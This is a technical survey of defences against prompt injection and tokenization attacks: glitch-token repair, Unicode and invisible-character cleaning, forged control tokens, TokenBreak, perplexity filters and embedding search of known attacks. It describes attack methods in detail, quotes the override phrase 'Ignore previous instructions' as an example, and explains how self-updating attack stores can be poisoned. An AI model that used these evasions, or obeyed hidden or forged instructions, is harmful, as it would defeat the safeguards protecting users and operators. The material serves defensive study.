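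Repairing glitch tokens can disturb a model's other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' own test, Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 45.3% to 41.7%. When Fan and colleagues applied GlitchProber to Yi-6B-Chat, its GSM8K score fell from 40.7% to 11.2%, although the scores of four other models changed by less than two points. A developer would therefore have to rerun the full set of benchmarks for each model.

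### Spelling the same string with other tokens

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually contains the pieces for many other splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chat models prompts split at random, in ways the models had not been trained on. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters reduced these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

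Base models, which have not yet learned from example requests and answers, produced garbled text under the same conditions. Zheng and colleagues found that both base and chat models can recover the meaning of unusually split text but treat it as if it contained spelling mistakes. A base model continues the text in the same style, mistakes included, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written, so respelling works as a repair for chat models.

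This repair may also work less well outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the experiment in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%, and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into many pieces. Both studies respelled the user's entire prompt, whereas a repair replaces only an occasional token, so its side effects should be much smaller.

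### Why deleting merge rules backfires

Deleting the byte-pair-encoding rule that creates a glitch token forces the tokenizer to pass the two shorter pieces to the model instead. Tang and colleagues deleted these rules for every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the whole vocabulary again. The deletion fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, so the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

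The total rose because there were almost five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens. Fixing 36.8% of 22,026 glitch tokens removes about 8,100 faults, while breaking 9.7% of 106,230 normal tokens creates about 10,300. Deletion also raised the glitch share in Qwen3.8-27B, from 11.86% to 12.74%, because it fixed 40.7% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones.

The normal tokens broke because the tokenizer builds them from shorter tokens, and some of those are glitch tokens. The Qwen tokenizer, for example, forms "rastructure" before it forms "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", it can no longer produce "Infrastructure" as a single token, so the word reaches the model as three tokens and fails the test. The deleted rule was harmless in that word, because the model never received "rastructure" as a separate token.

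Deleting more rules splits the token into smaller pieces. Each further step broke more normal tokens without reliably fixing more glitch tokens. On Llama, the share of glitch tokens fixed fell from 36.8% to 33.1%, then rose to 37.8%, while on Qwen it peaked at the second level.

A separate program can replace only the glitch tokens in the tokenizer's output, which avoids the damage to normal tokens because the tokenizer keeps all its rules. But when Tang and colleagues split each glitch token into the two pieces from which the tokenizer had built it, they fixed only 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens on three models. Splitting them into single characters or bytes, with no limit on length, fixed 48% to 54%. Evidently, a fixed splitting rule is not enough, and each token needs its own spelling.

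### How GlitchPatch chooses a spelling

GlitchPatch, which Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests several spellings of each glitch token on the model and stores the best one in a table. The developer must be able to run the model and control the token IDs that enter it, but does not need to read or change the weights.

For each glitch token, the program treats the positions between its bytes as points on a line. It links two points if a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them, so every route from the first point to the last is a valid spelling of the same string. The links can use any normal token in the vocabulary, not just the pieces from which the tokenizer built the glitch token. Restricting the search to those pieces reduced the share of tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.5% to 73.8%.

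Testing every route would take too long, so GlitchPatch first ranks them by a cheaper score:

J(p) = Σ f(v) + 0.5 Σ f(u, v) + 0.02 Δ

Here f(v) is the share of three short test prompts on which the model fails with token v, f(u, v) is the same share for neighbouring tokens u and v, and Δ is the number of tokens that spelling p adds to the input. The eight routes with the lowest scores go on to full testing, and none may add more than eight tokens.

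A candidate must first pass three tests, one each for repetition, spelling and length. The program then compares it with the original token on 12 further prompts, which include spelling the string backwards and picking it out of a list. The candidate's utility is

U = N_fix / m − κ N_reg / m₊ − λ Δ / B

The repair gain is N_fix, the number of prompts that the original failed and the candidate passes, divided by the total number of prompts, m = 12. The regression penalty uses N_reg, the number of prompts that the original passed and the candidate fails, divided by m₊, the number that the original passed. By default κ is 2, which penalizes these failures heavily. The length penalty uses λ = 0.02 and the limit B = 8. A candidate needs a utility above 0.05.

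Take an invented glitch token, "plimbrodata", for which the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts. Suppose that the spelling "pl", "imbro", "data" fixes seven of the eight failures and breaks nothing. It adds two tokens, so

U = 7/12 − 2 × 0/4 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.583 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.578

The spelling "plimbro", "data" adds only one token and fixes all eight failures, but breaks one prompt that used to work:

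U = 8/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.667 − 0.500 − 0.0025 = 0.164

Both spellings pass 11 of the 12 prompts, but GlitchPatch scores the first clearly higher because losing one of the four prompts that passed originally lowers the score six times as much as fixing another prompt raises it. Length hardly matters, since even eight extra tokens would subtract only 0.02. In practice, the heavy penalty for lost prompts also rarely changes the result. Raising κ from 1 to 2 increased the share of tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.2% to 87.5%.

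GlitchPatch then tests the winning candidate on four prompts that it did not use in the selection. If the candidate fails any of them, GlitchPatch leaves the token unchanged and does not try the runner-up. Trying candidates until one passed would turn the confirmation into another round of selection, and some would pass by luck.

When the model is in use, the tokenizer works as usual. A program then looks up each token number in the table, replaces those that have an entry, and passes the new sequence to the model. The new sequence decodes to the same text as the original. Requests with a replacement took 0.33% to 0.71% longer on the three models for which Tang and colleagues measured this separately.

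### How well the repairs work

Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on ten models with a total of 265,098 glitch tokens and about 1.58 million normal ones. The fix rate is the share of glitch tokens that pass all three tests after repair.

| Method | What it changes | Mean fix rate | Normal tokens broken, all models | Mean preparation time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers in the input | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |
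| GlitchCleaner | Extra module in later layers | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchEdit | Token embedding | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchProber | Activations in later layers | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | About 9% |

GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate on every model, from 80.5% on Gemma-4-E4B to 91.0% on Llama-3.1-70B. On average, the share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.88% to 2.27%.

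GlitchPatch caused no regressions because the test presents normal tokens one at a time and GlitchPatch never replaces them. This is a small advantage, since even the worst alternative broke fewer than one normal token in 2,000. Tang and colleagues also ran a more informative test of whether a replacement disturbs the text around it. They put repaired tokens into 1,500 passages and asked questions about the other words. Six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so there was no sign of harm.

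The developers of the competing methods reported much better results. Zhang and colleagues reported an average repair rate of 50.06% for GlitchProber on five older models, about twice the figure in the table. They counted only failures to repeat a token. GlitchProber's repair rate in the newer comparison was just 22.9% by the same criterion, so the criterion does not explain the gap. The two tests used different models, and GlitchProber's layer choices and constants need adjusting for each model. The competitor running the newer comparison may not have found the best settings.

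The discrepancy is clearest for GlitchCleaner, because both teams tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fan and colleagues reported a repair rate of 95.1%, while Tang and colleagues reported a fix rate of 68.1%. Fan and colleagues apparently tested the module on the same listed tokens they had trained it on, with the same wording, so it may have partly memorised the answers. Tang and colleagues followed better practice by using different prompts for selection and for the final test, although both sets covered repetition, spelling and length.

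The practical tasks that Tang and colleagues used to check their glitch tokens are a more independent test. GlitchPatch raised the five models' average accuracy on these tasks from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for GlitchCleaner. It is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures the glitch tokens caused without results for normal tokens on the same tasks.

The measured slowdowns also vary. Fan and colleagues timed Llama 2 7B Chat at 66.3 tokens per second on its own, 62.8 with GlitchCleaner and 11.8 with a simple implementation of GlitchProber. That implementation cut speed by 82%, compared with the 9% in the table.

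GlitchPatch cannot repair every glitch token. Of the 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 (5%) are single bytes or short basic units that no combination of normal tokens can spell. Another 2,208 had at least one possible spelling but stayed broken, mostly because no candidate spelling had a high enough utility. GlitchPatch succeeded more often on tokens with more possible spellings, repairing 85.4% of those with one to three and 98.7% of those with more than 50.

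### Glitch tokens and harmful requests

Tang and colleagues also tested whether repairs make models safer. They inserted randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and had another model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judge the answers. On a sample of 100, it agreed with two human judges 93% of the time. Before repair, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe. The rate fell to 6.1% with GlitchPatch, 8.8% with GlitchEdit, 15.6% with GlitchCleaner and 21.2% with GlitchProber.

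GlitchPatch left the wording of the requests unchanged, so the drop must come from the different token numbers. But the test has no baseline without glitch tokens, so there are two possible explanations. If the models would have given unsafe answers to about 6% of the plain requests, the glitch tokens caused most of the failures and the repair removed nearly all of their effect. If the rate for plain requests was closer to 20%, the glitch tokens added little, and the unusual spelling itself made the models more cautious. Unusual spellings can also make models less cautious. Ghosh and Jyothi cite a 2025 study in which carefully chosen splits of malicious English text bypassed models' safety training. Running the same requests without an inserted string, and again with a rare but normal word, would help show which explanation is right.

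In their August paper, Tang and colleagues reported an unsafe rate of 96.36% before repair and 2.87% after GlitchEdit. Those experiments set out to exploit glitch tokens, whereas the later test chose them at random, which may explain much of the difference. A determined attacker can pick the tokens that work best, so 23.4% probably underestimates the risk from one. Such an attacker would also look for tokens that a repair missed, and GlitchPatch leaves about 15% of glitch tokens unrepaired.

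### Keeping a repair up to date

A GlitchPatch table is valid only for the tokenizer and exact model weights used to build it. After fine-tuning, the model may handle the glitch tokens and their replacements differently, so every new checkpoint (saved version of the weights) needs a new table. The developer must first audit the vocabulary again and then build the table, which took between 22 minutes and just over two hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors. The same applies to the other three repairs, which rely on embeddings or activations that also change with training.

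For a company that runs its own chat model, GlitchPatch is currently the most practical choice, mainly because removing the table restores the original system. Tokens without an entry in the table are hard to block outright, because single bytes and short units may appear in ordinary text, especially in less common scripts. It is safer to log them and refuse them only in fields where they have no legitimate use, such as an order number. A developer who still controls the tokenizer and training data can prevent many glitch tokens from arising.

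## Cleaning text before it is checked

Two sentences can look identical but contain different characters, which lets an attacker hide an instruction from a detector. Cleaning converts such variants to one form before the text reaches the detector and the model, but every cleaning step can also damage legitimate text. A reasonable compromise is to clean the text lightly and give the same copy to both the model and the detector. The detector can also check more heavily cleaned versions that never reach the model.

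### Normalisation and look-alike letters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, often has several ways to write the same text. An é can be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. NFC normalisation turns both into the single character and is safe for nearly all text. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces characters with simpler equivalents, so full-width letters and many ornamental alphabets become plain letters that a detector is more likely to recognise.

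NFKC also turns 10⁹ into 109. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2020) warns that such replacements can cause problems in mathematics, where a character's form may carry meaning. The Consortium considers NFKC most suitable for restricted uses such as identifiers. The detector's extra copy should therefore use NFKC, while the model should get text normalized with NFC.

Neither form changes a Cyrillic а into the Latin a it resembles, because they are different letters. The Consortium publishes a separate list of look-alikes, which covers about 6,565 characters according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A program can use the list to replace the characters in a string with standard look-alikes, then compare the resulting "skeleton" with that of a known phrase. Documentation on MetaCPAN for one such program warns against displaying, storing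 or transmitting the skeleton. If the program wrote it back into the text, the Russian word "сор" (litter) would become "cop". The list can also conflict with NFKC, which turns the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into s, while the list turns it into f.

### Invisible characters

Unicode's Tags block repeats the ordinary keyboard characters as code points that almost no font displays, so a document can contain a hidden sentence. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that Unicode originally included these characters to mark a text's language.

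*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Without tools, the models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 16.9% of trials. When they could run Python, and so decode the characters with a program, they followed it in 1.6% to 71.2%. But in most trials the system prompt included hints about the encoding, and an attacker who controls only a web page can't add those. When there were no hints, the rates were at most 1.1% without tools and 11% with them. All five models are now at least a generation old, so a defender shouldn't rely on these low rates.

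NFKC leaves tag characters in place, so a program has to remove them by code point. In software that stores text as UTF-16, this may take several passes, according to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*. Removing every tag character breaks the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain them, according to trackr.live's *Unicode Tag Smuggling Is Prompt Injection With a Byte Signature*. A better rule allows them only inside a complete flag sequence. Even that rule would erase the watermarks in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which hides tag characters in assignment briefs to help teachers recognise answers copied from a chatbot.

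Zero-width characters need more care because some ordinary text depends on them. Family emoji are simpler emoji linked by zero-width joiners, and Persian and several Indic scripts use joiners or non-joiners to get the right letter shapes. Graves recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages create. One of the encodings in the experiment needed 96 zero-width characters for a 12-character instruction, and a run that long has no use in normal writing.

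Compiling a complete list of characters to remove is hard. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found 130 that were invisible in all three, but other programs may display some of them. Yeung's *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (2026) describes how text can also be hidden using variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a character. Unicode puts these in a different category, so a filter limited to control and format characters misses them.

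### Encoded passages

An attacker can also write an instruction in a cipher or in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model may decode the instruction even when a detector cannot. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects such passages by their average number of characters per token. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from ordinary text, so encoded text splits into more tokens, each shorter on average. In the paper's example, a 613-character English passage took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-shifting cipher, it took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

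The test used about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, accuracy was at least 99.1% for every encoding and tokenizer. For each tokenizer, accuracy was the same on four of the five encodings, which suggests that nearly all the errors on those four were false alarms, on roughly 0.4% to 1.2% of harmless prompts.

False alarms are probably more common in real traffic, where program code, encryption keys and embedded images also split into short tokens. Chinese and Arabic text also looks encoded by this measure, so Zychlinski and Kainan first use GPT-2's tokenizer to recognise such scripts. They did not test encoded Chinese or Arabic. To find a short encoded passage inside normal text, they apply the threshold to a sliding window of a few tokens. Deleting flagged text would break attachments and keys, so it is safer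 to decode a copy for the detector and leave the original unchanged.

### Text that imitates control tokens

In a chat, reserved tokens, also called control tokens, mark where each party's text begins and ends. In open models, the spellings of these tokens are public, and the tokenizer normally converts them into the reserved tokens wherever they occur. A web page that contains these spellings can therefore end its own section and start what looks to the model like a new message from the system or user.

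Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models, and every one converted text in a user message into a reserved token. The usual remedy is an option in Hugging Face's tokenizer software that splits special tokens into ordinary pieces. With the option on, 56.6% were still vulnerable, because it splits only tokens that the developers labelled as special. Many developers had not labelled the tokens that mark tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found tool tokens that the option does not split in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models.

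Filtering the markers out of the text blocks the attack but damages legitimate work, such as debugging a chat program's logs. Yang and colleagues asked five models to copy, identify, count or redact markers in such logs. Average accuracy was 8.5% with no defence, partly because copying a marker can end the model's own turn. Accuracy fell to 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers, but rose to 23.0% when it replaced them with a placeholder and 24.1% when it substituted full-width look-alikes.

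Their own method raised accuracy to 59.9%. The server inserts its template's reserved tokens directly as numbers, then sends all other text through a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce them. A forged marker therefore reaches the model with its characters unchanged, but as ordinary tokens. None of 16,415 altered spellings produced a reserved token, and attack-free prompts produced the same tokens as before.

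The effect on attacks is less consistent. When the system message only described the task, forged user turns succeeded 99.9% of the time with standard tokenization and 92.8% with the new method. The success rate fell from 33.1% to 7.4% for forged tool results, but rose from 46.9% to 68.0% for forged system messages. The method helped more when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data. With that instruction, the method cut the success rate of forged user turns from 98.3% to 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral-3-8B.

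Zhan and colleagues measured larger benefits on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result. They kept the text identical and changed only whether the markers were encoded as reserved tokens or split into ordinary ones. Because splitting a marker lengthens the input, they compared against a version that kept the reserved tokens but split ordinary words to add the same number of tokens. Splitting the markers reduced attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four models, but by at most 8 points on Qwen3-8B.

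The two studies differ most on Llama-3.1-8B, probably because Yang and colleagues' basic attack was so easy. The model only had to output a fixed string, and the attack worked 99.7% of the time even with the markers as ordinary text, so reserved tokens could hardly raise the success rate.

An attacker can also adapt by trying alternative spellings. When Zhan and colleagues searched 115 to 133 of them per model, the best had attack success rates within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without the defense. Separate encoding is still worth using because it adds almost no overhead, but it cannot stop text that only resembles a marker.

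### When the detector misreads a word that the model understands

A detector is usually a small model whose tokenizer differs from that of the model it protects. In June 2025 the security company HiddenLayer announced TokenBreak, an attack that exploits this difference. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) found in *The TokenBreak Attack* that small misspellings could split the words a detector relies on into unrelated pieces, while the protected model still understood the sentence.

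Detectors that used byte-pair encoding or WordPiece were vulnerable, but those that used Unigram were not. WordPiece splits a word from left to right, taking the longest vocabulary entry that fits at each step, so an extra letter at the start can change every later split. Unigram assigns a probability to each entry and picks the most probable split of the whole word, which is more likely to keep the original word intact.

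The researchers mainly recommended choosing detectors with Unigram tokenizers. They also suggested training detectors on examples of the bypass and checking how text is tokenized (The Hacker News, 2025). Giving the detector the model's tokenizer would probably not be enough. Zheng and colleagues found that large chat models cope well with unusual splits, but a small detector may not. A Unigram detector can still miss a misspelling it has never seen, so training on misspelled attacks makes sense with any tokenizer. Yeung still listed TokenBreak as a threat in May 2026 and advised inspecting both the raw text and the tokens. PIDS-Bench, a benchmark for injection detectors, also includes disguised attacks.

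### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. The perplexity is 3.2, as if the model had chosen among about three equally likely tokens each time. Four random tokens with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.0001 have a perplexity of about 3,160. A filter rejects any text above a chosen threshold.

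Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023 as a defence against attacks such as GCG, which searches for strings that make a model comply and usually produces gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain and colleagues tested a filter on whole prompts and on windows of ten tokens. Attacks that also aimed for low perplexity could almost always pass the whole-prompt filter, but passed the windowed one less reliably. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) reports that Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 that filtering on perplexity alone could cause many false alarms.

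Later measurements show why the filter works only on some attacks. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities between about 5.6 and 320 for plain requests from a standard test set. Most GCG attacks scored above 6,000, but attacks from AutoDAN, which writes fluent text, scored between 12 and 270. No threshold could block the AutoDAN attacks without also blocking many plain requests.

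Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that a perplexity filter caught most random-looking attacks but performed poorly against attacks in readable English. In tests on Gemini 1.5, the filter caught 75% of random-looking attacks on the Flash model with no false alarms on harmless emails, and 69% on the Pro model with a false-positive rate of 1%. Code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every kind of text.

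Most prompt injections are ordinary sentences, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation* used GPT-2 to compute perplexity for a published set of injections and harmless prompts, and found the two distributions "nearly inseparable". The paper tested only one dataset and one model, but its result agrees with those of the AutoDAN and Gemini tests.

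Even when malicious documents have much higher perplexity than clean ones, attackers may be able to close the gap. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), malicious documents had an average perplexity of 154.1, compared with 46.6 for clean ones, but a simple change to the malicious documents let them evade the filter entirely. Perplexity is still useful as an extra, low-compute check for gibberish, preferably measured over short windows of text.

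### Putting the steps in order

The order of the cleaning steps matters because one step can undo another. For example, removing an invisible character from the middle of a forged marker restores the marker, so the control-token defence has to come after this step.

1. Save the raw text and scan it for hidden characters. A concealed test sentence should trigger an alarm, and a Scottish flag should not.
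2. Remove unwanted invisible characters until another pass changes nothing, then apply NFC. Family emoji, Hindi and Persian samples should still display correctly, and 10⁹ should still be 10⁹.
3. Make the detector's extra copies with NFKC, look-alike skeletons and decoded passages. The detector should catch a known attack in each disguise.
4. Run the detector and any perplexity filter. A digital fingerprint of the lightly cleaned text that passes should match that of the text sent to the tokenizer.
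5. Encode untrusted text separately from the template. The result should contain no reserved tokens and decode to exactly the approved text. The test samples should include leading spaces, accents and emoji, because Zhan and colleagues found that a common shortcut works on plain markers but loses these.
6. Replace any glitch tokens, then repeat the checks from step 5.

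## Searching inputs for known injections with embeddings

Attackers copy and reword one another's injections, so a defender can catch many of them by comparing incoming text with known attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that rules that look for fixed phrases fail once somebody swaps in synonyms. Embedding search tolerates such changes better because it compares passages by meaning. An encoder model computes an embedding for each passage of the cleaned input, and a program flags the input if any passage's embedding is close to that of a stored attack.

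### Building the search

The defender first collects attacks from public datasets, security tests and real incidents. Even a small collection can be useful, since a few dozen templates accounted for nearly all the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' survey of the web.

The defender then chooses an encoder. Embeddings from different encoders are not comparable, so the stored attacks and the inputs must go through the same one, according to the documentation for *Vigil*, an open-source scanner. The defender should also keep the text of every attack, since changing encoders requires recomputing all the embeddings.

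When an input arrives, the program cuts it into overlapping chunks, and the encoder computes an embedding for each. The program then compares every chunk with the stored attacks, usually by cosine similarity. For a chunk with embedding u and an attack with embedding v, this is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 minus the cosine distance used in vocabulary audits, so a higher value means a closer match. Some tools report the distance instead. In an example from *Vigil*, the input "Ignore previous instructions" has a distance of almost 0 from its stored copy, 0.032 from "Ignore earlier instructions" and 0.071 from "Ignore preceding instructions".

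Comparing a chunk with every stored attack takes about 77 million multiplications if the store has 100,000 embeddings of 768 numbers each. That is manageable for one chunk but adds up over many long pages. Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of this work. One common method groups neighbouring embeddings in advance. With 400 groups of 250, the program compares the chunk with the 400 group centres and then with the 2,500 embeddings in the ten nearest groups, for a total of 2,900 comparisons instead of 100,000. Another method links each embedding to some of its neighbours and follows the links to embeddings closer to the chunk's.

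Both methods can miss the closest attack, for example when it lies just inside a group that the program skipped. The defender can measure how often this happens by running the full search on a sample of inputs. With only a few thousand stored attacks, the full search is usually fast enough to run on every input.

The program flags the input if the highest similarity exceeds a threshold. *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024) suggests setting the threshold by storing 75% of the known attacks of each type and tuning on the other 25% and many harmless prompts. The best threshold also depends on how rare attacks are in real traffic. Once the search is running, the defender adds the attacks it missed to the store.

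### Choosing the chunk size

A single embedding for a whole page would hide a short injection. To see why, suppose that the embedding of a text is the average of the embeddings of its parts, weighted by length. Let a be the embedding of the injection and b that of the harmless remainder, both of length 1. If the two are unrelated, they are at right angles. When the injection fills a share s of the page, the page's embedding is sa + (1 − s)b, and its similarity to a stored copy of the injection is

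s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

For an injection that fills 5% of the page, this gives 0.05 / 0.951, or about 0.05, which is hardly different from the value for a clean page. For one that fills half a chunk, it gives 0.5 / 0.707, or about 0.71.

The same formula shows how small the chunks must be. To reach a threshold t, the injection has to fill at least this share of a chunk:

s = t / (t + √(1 − t²))

With a threshold of 0.8, the share is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. If the shortest injection worth catching has 40 tokens, a chunk should have no more than 70. Neighbouring chunks should overlap by 40 tokens so that at least one contains the whole injection. A new chunk then starts every 30 tokens, so a page of 2,000 tokens produces 66 chunks.

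Each of those chunks can cause a false alarm. If one harmless chunk in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and the chunks behave independently, about 6.4% of harmless pages of this length will trigger an alarm. Using small chunks also splits long attacks into pieces, and it may be that no piece resembles the complete attack in the store. The defender can cut the stored attacks to the same size, but some pieces will then be harmless sentences that match ordinary text. Running a second search with larger chunks is probably safer.

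### Where the averaging model fails

Real encoders seldom give unrelated texts a similarity of zero. Gakh compared 50 harmless prompts with a store of known attacks, and the closest had a similarity of 0.823. The weakest match among 1,000 attacks of the "ignore previous instructions" type scored 0.839. If unrelated texts typically have a similarity of 0.7, the averaging model gives 0.73 for a page that is 5% injection and 0.92 for a chunk that is half injection. A threshold therefore has to be based on measurements from the encoder in use. Rebuff, another open-source tool, has a default threshold of 0.9, which caught none of Gakh's 5,081 attacks.

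The harmless part of a page may also cover several topics. If a page consists of 20 equally long, unrelated passages, the other 19 partly cancel one another. An injection that fills one of them then has a similarity of 1/√20, or about 0.22, to its stored copy. That is higher than 0.05 but still far too low to reveal the injection.

Encoders also don't weight every token equally. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a short prefix raised the similarity between a malicious text and a user's question from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. In the averaging model, a prefix that makes up a tenth of a text could raise the similarity from 0 to only 0.11. An injection may therefore affect a chunk's embedding much more, or much less, than its length suggests. The formula gives a starting point for the chunk size, which the defender should then test by inserting known attacks into real pages.

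Encoders also have a maximum input length, such as 512 tokens for Contriever, an open model. If the software silently cuts off any text past that limit, an injection further down the page never reaches the encoder. Chunking solves this problem too.

### Rebuff and Vigil

Rebuff and Vigil, both from 2023, helped make embedding search a common part of injection defences. Pienaar and Anver's *Rebuff* describes four layers: simple text rules, a language model that rates the input, a search over embeddings of earlier attacks, and canary tokens. A canary token is a random string that the software adds to the developer's hidden instructions. If the string appears in an answer, the user has probably got the model to reveal those instructions. Despite the name, a canary token need not be a single token in the model's vocabulary.

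Rebuff can then add the embedding of the user's input to the store, so similar inputs match next time. Pienaar and Anver called the tool "self-hardening" for this reason, though they warned that skilled attackers might still get past it.

Vigil combines embedding search with text rules, a trained classifier, canary tokens and a comparison of each prompt with the model's response. It comes with two datasets of known attacks, one of attempts to override instructions and one of jailbreaks. When several scanners flag an input, Vigil can automatically add it to its store of known attacks. The developer can also tell the model to include a canary token in every answer. If the token is missing, an attacker may have replaced the model's task.

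The canary tokens worked poorly in practice. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, attacked an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and got it to reveal its instructions thousands of times. With the default settings, Vigil's canary check detected none of these leaks, and Rebuff's detected at most 1% for any type of attack. The model repeated the instructions but left out the token, apparently because it did not treat the token as part of them. When they added a sentence telling the model when to include the token, Rebuff's detection rate rose to between 41% and 94%, depending on the type of attack. Without that change, Rebuff would have added almost none of these attacks to its store.

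Neither tool is a good choice for a new system. Rebuff's last release was in January 2024, and its developers archived the project on 16 May 2025, according to Cankurt in *Rebuff*. The company behind it had moved its work to another tool, LLM Guard, which it has since also archived. Vigil's documentation still describes it as an experimental early version.

### How a store can fill with bad entries

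A store that updates itself also lets attackers influence what it blocks. Suppose a shop's chatbot stores an embedding of every message that makes it reveal its canary token. An attacker sends a message that is 90% an ordinary question about refunds and 10% a request for the hidden instructions. If the attack works, the chatbot stores an embedding of the whole message. In the averaging model, this embedding has a similarity of 0.99 to that of the ordinary question, so the search starts blocking customers who ask about refunds.

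The same thing can happen by accident if the system stores a harmless message that it wrongly flagged. Similar harmless messages will then match it, and storing those too widens the range of text that the search blocks.

One remedy is to store only the chunk that contains the attack. The defender can also have new entries reviewed and tested against a sample of normal traffic before using them. The sample won't cover everything users might ask later, such as questions about a product that the shop launches next month. Recording the origin of each entry makes it easier to remove a bad batch later.

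The jailbreak detector in *From static to adaptive* (2025) first keeps new samples in a short-term memory and excludes them from the search to prevent contamination. It also stores harmless examples, which should reduce false alarms. But an attacker who gets an injection into the harmless collection could make similar attacks look safe.

### How well the search works

Gakh and Bahsi's comparison of LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff has the most detailed results. They wrote 1,000 attacks in each of 11 styles and added 1,000 harmless prompts. Each attack had made their assistant reveal its instructions. With embedding search alone, Vigil had a recall of 85.9% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Rebuff, using the same stored attacks, had a recall of 87.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.7%. When Gakh and Bahsi added attacks with disguised letters to Rebuff's store, its recall rose to 93% and its false-positive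 rate fell to 0.6%.

The table shows recall for four of the styles, at slightly different thresholds from those behind some of the totals.

| Style of attack | Vigil | Rebuff | Rebuff with added attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the instructions | 85.9% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Request to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes | 55.9% | 71.8% | 99.7% |
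| Long run of repeated characters | 62.5% | 71.2% | 75.9% |

The search caught every attack of the type already common in the store. Adding disguised attacks to the store solved most of the search's problems with disguised letters. Repeated characters still caused trouble, probably because they dilute the request much as harmless text on a long page does.

The complete tools combine several checks, although LLM Guard relied on a trained classifier alone. It caught 99.9% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 12.7% of the harmless prompts. Rebuff, with Gakh and Bahsi's improved canary check and other adjustments, caught 98.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless prompts. Vigil wrongly flagged none but caught only 83.8% of the attacks.

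Vigil's recall was low largely because it required both the classifier and the embedding search to flag an input, unless a text rule or canary token had raised the alarm. It could therefore miss an attack that the classifier recognised if the store held nothing similar. Gakh and Bahsi recommend letting a match in the store raise an alarm by itself, with a threshold strict enough to avoid nearly all false alarms. Their combination of checks matched Rebuff's recall and cut the false-positive rate to 1.6%.

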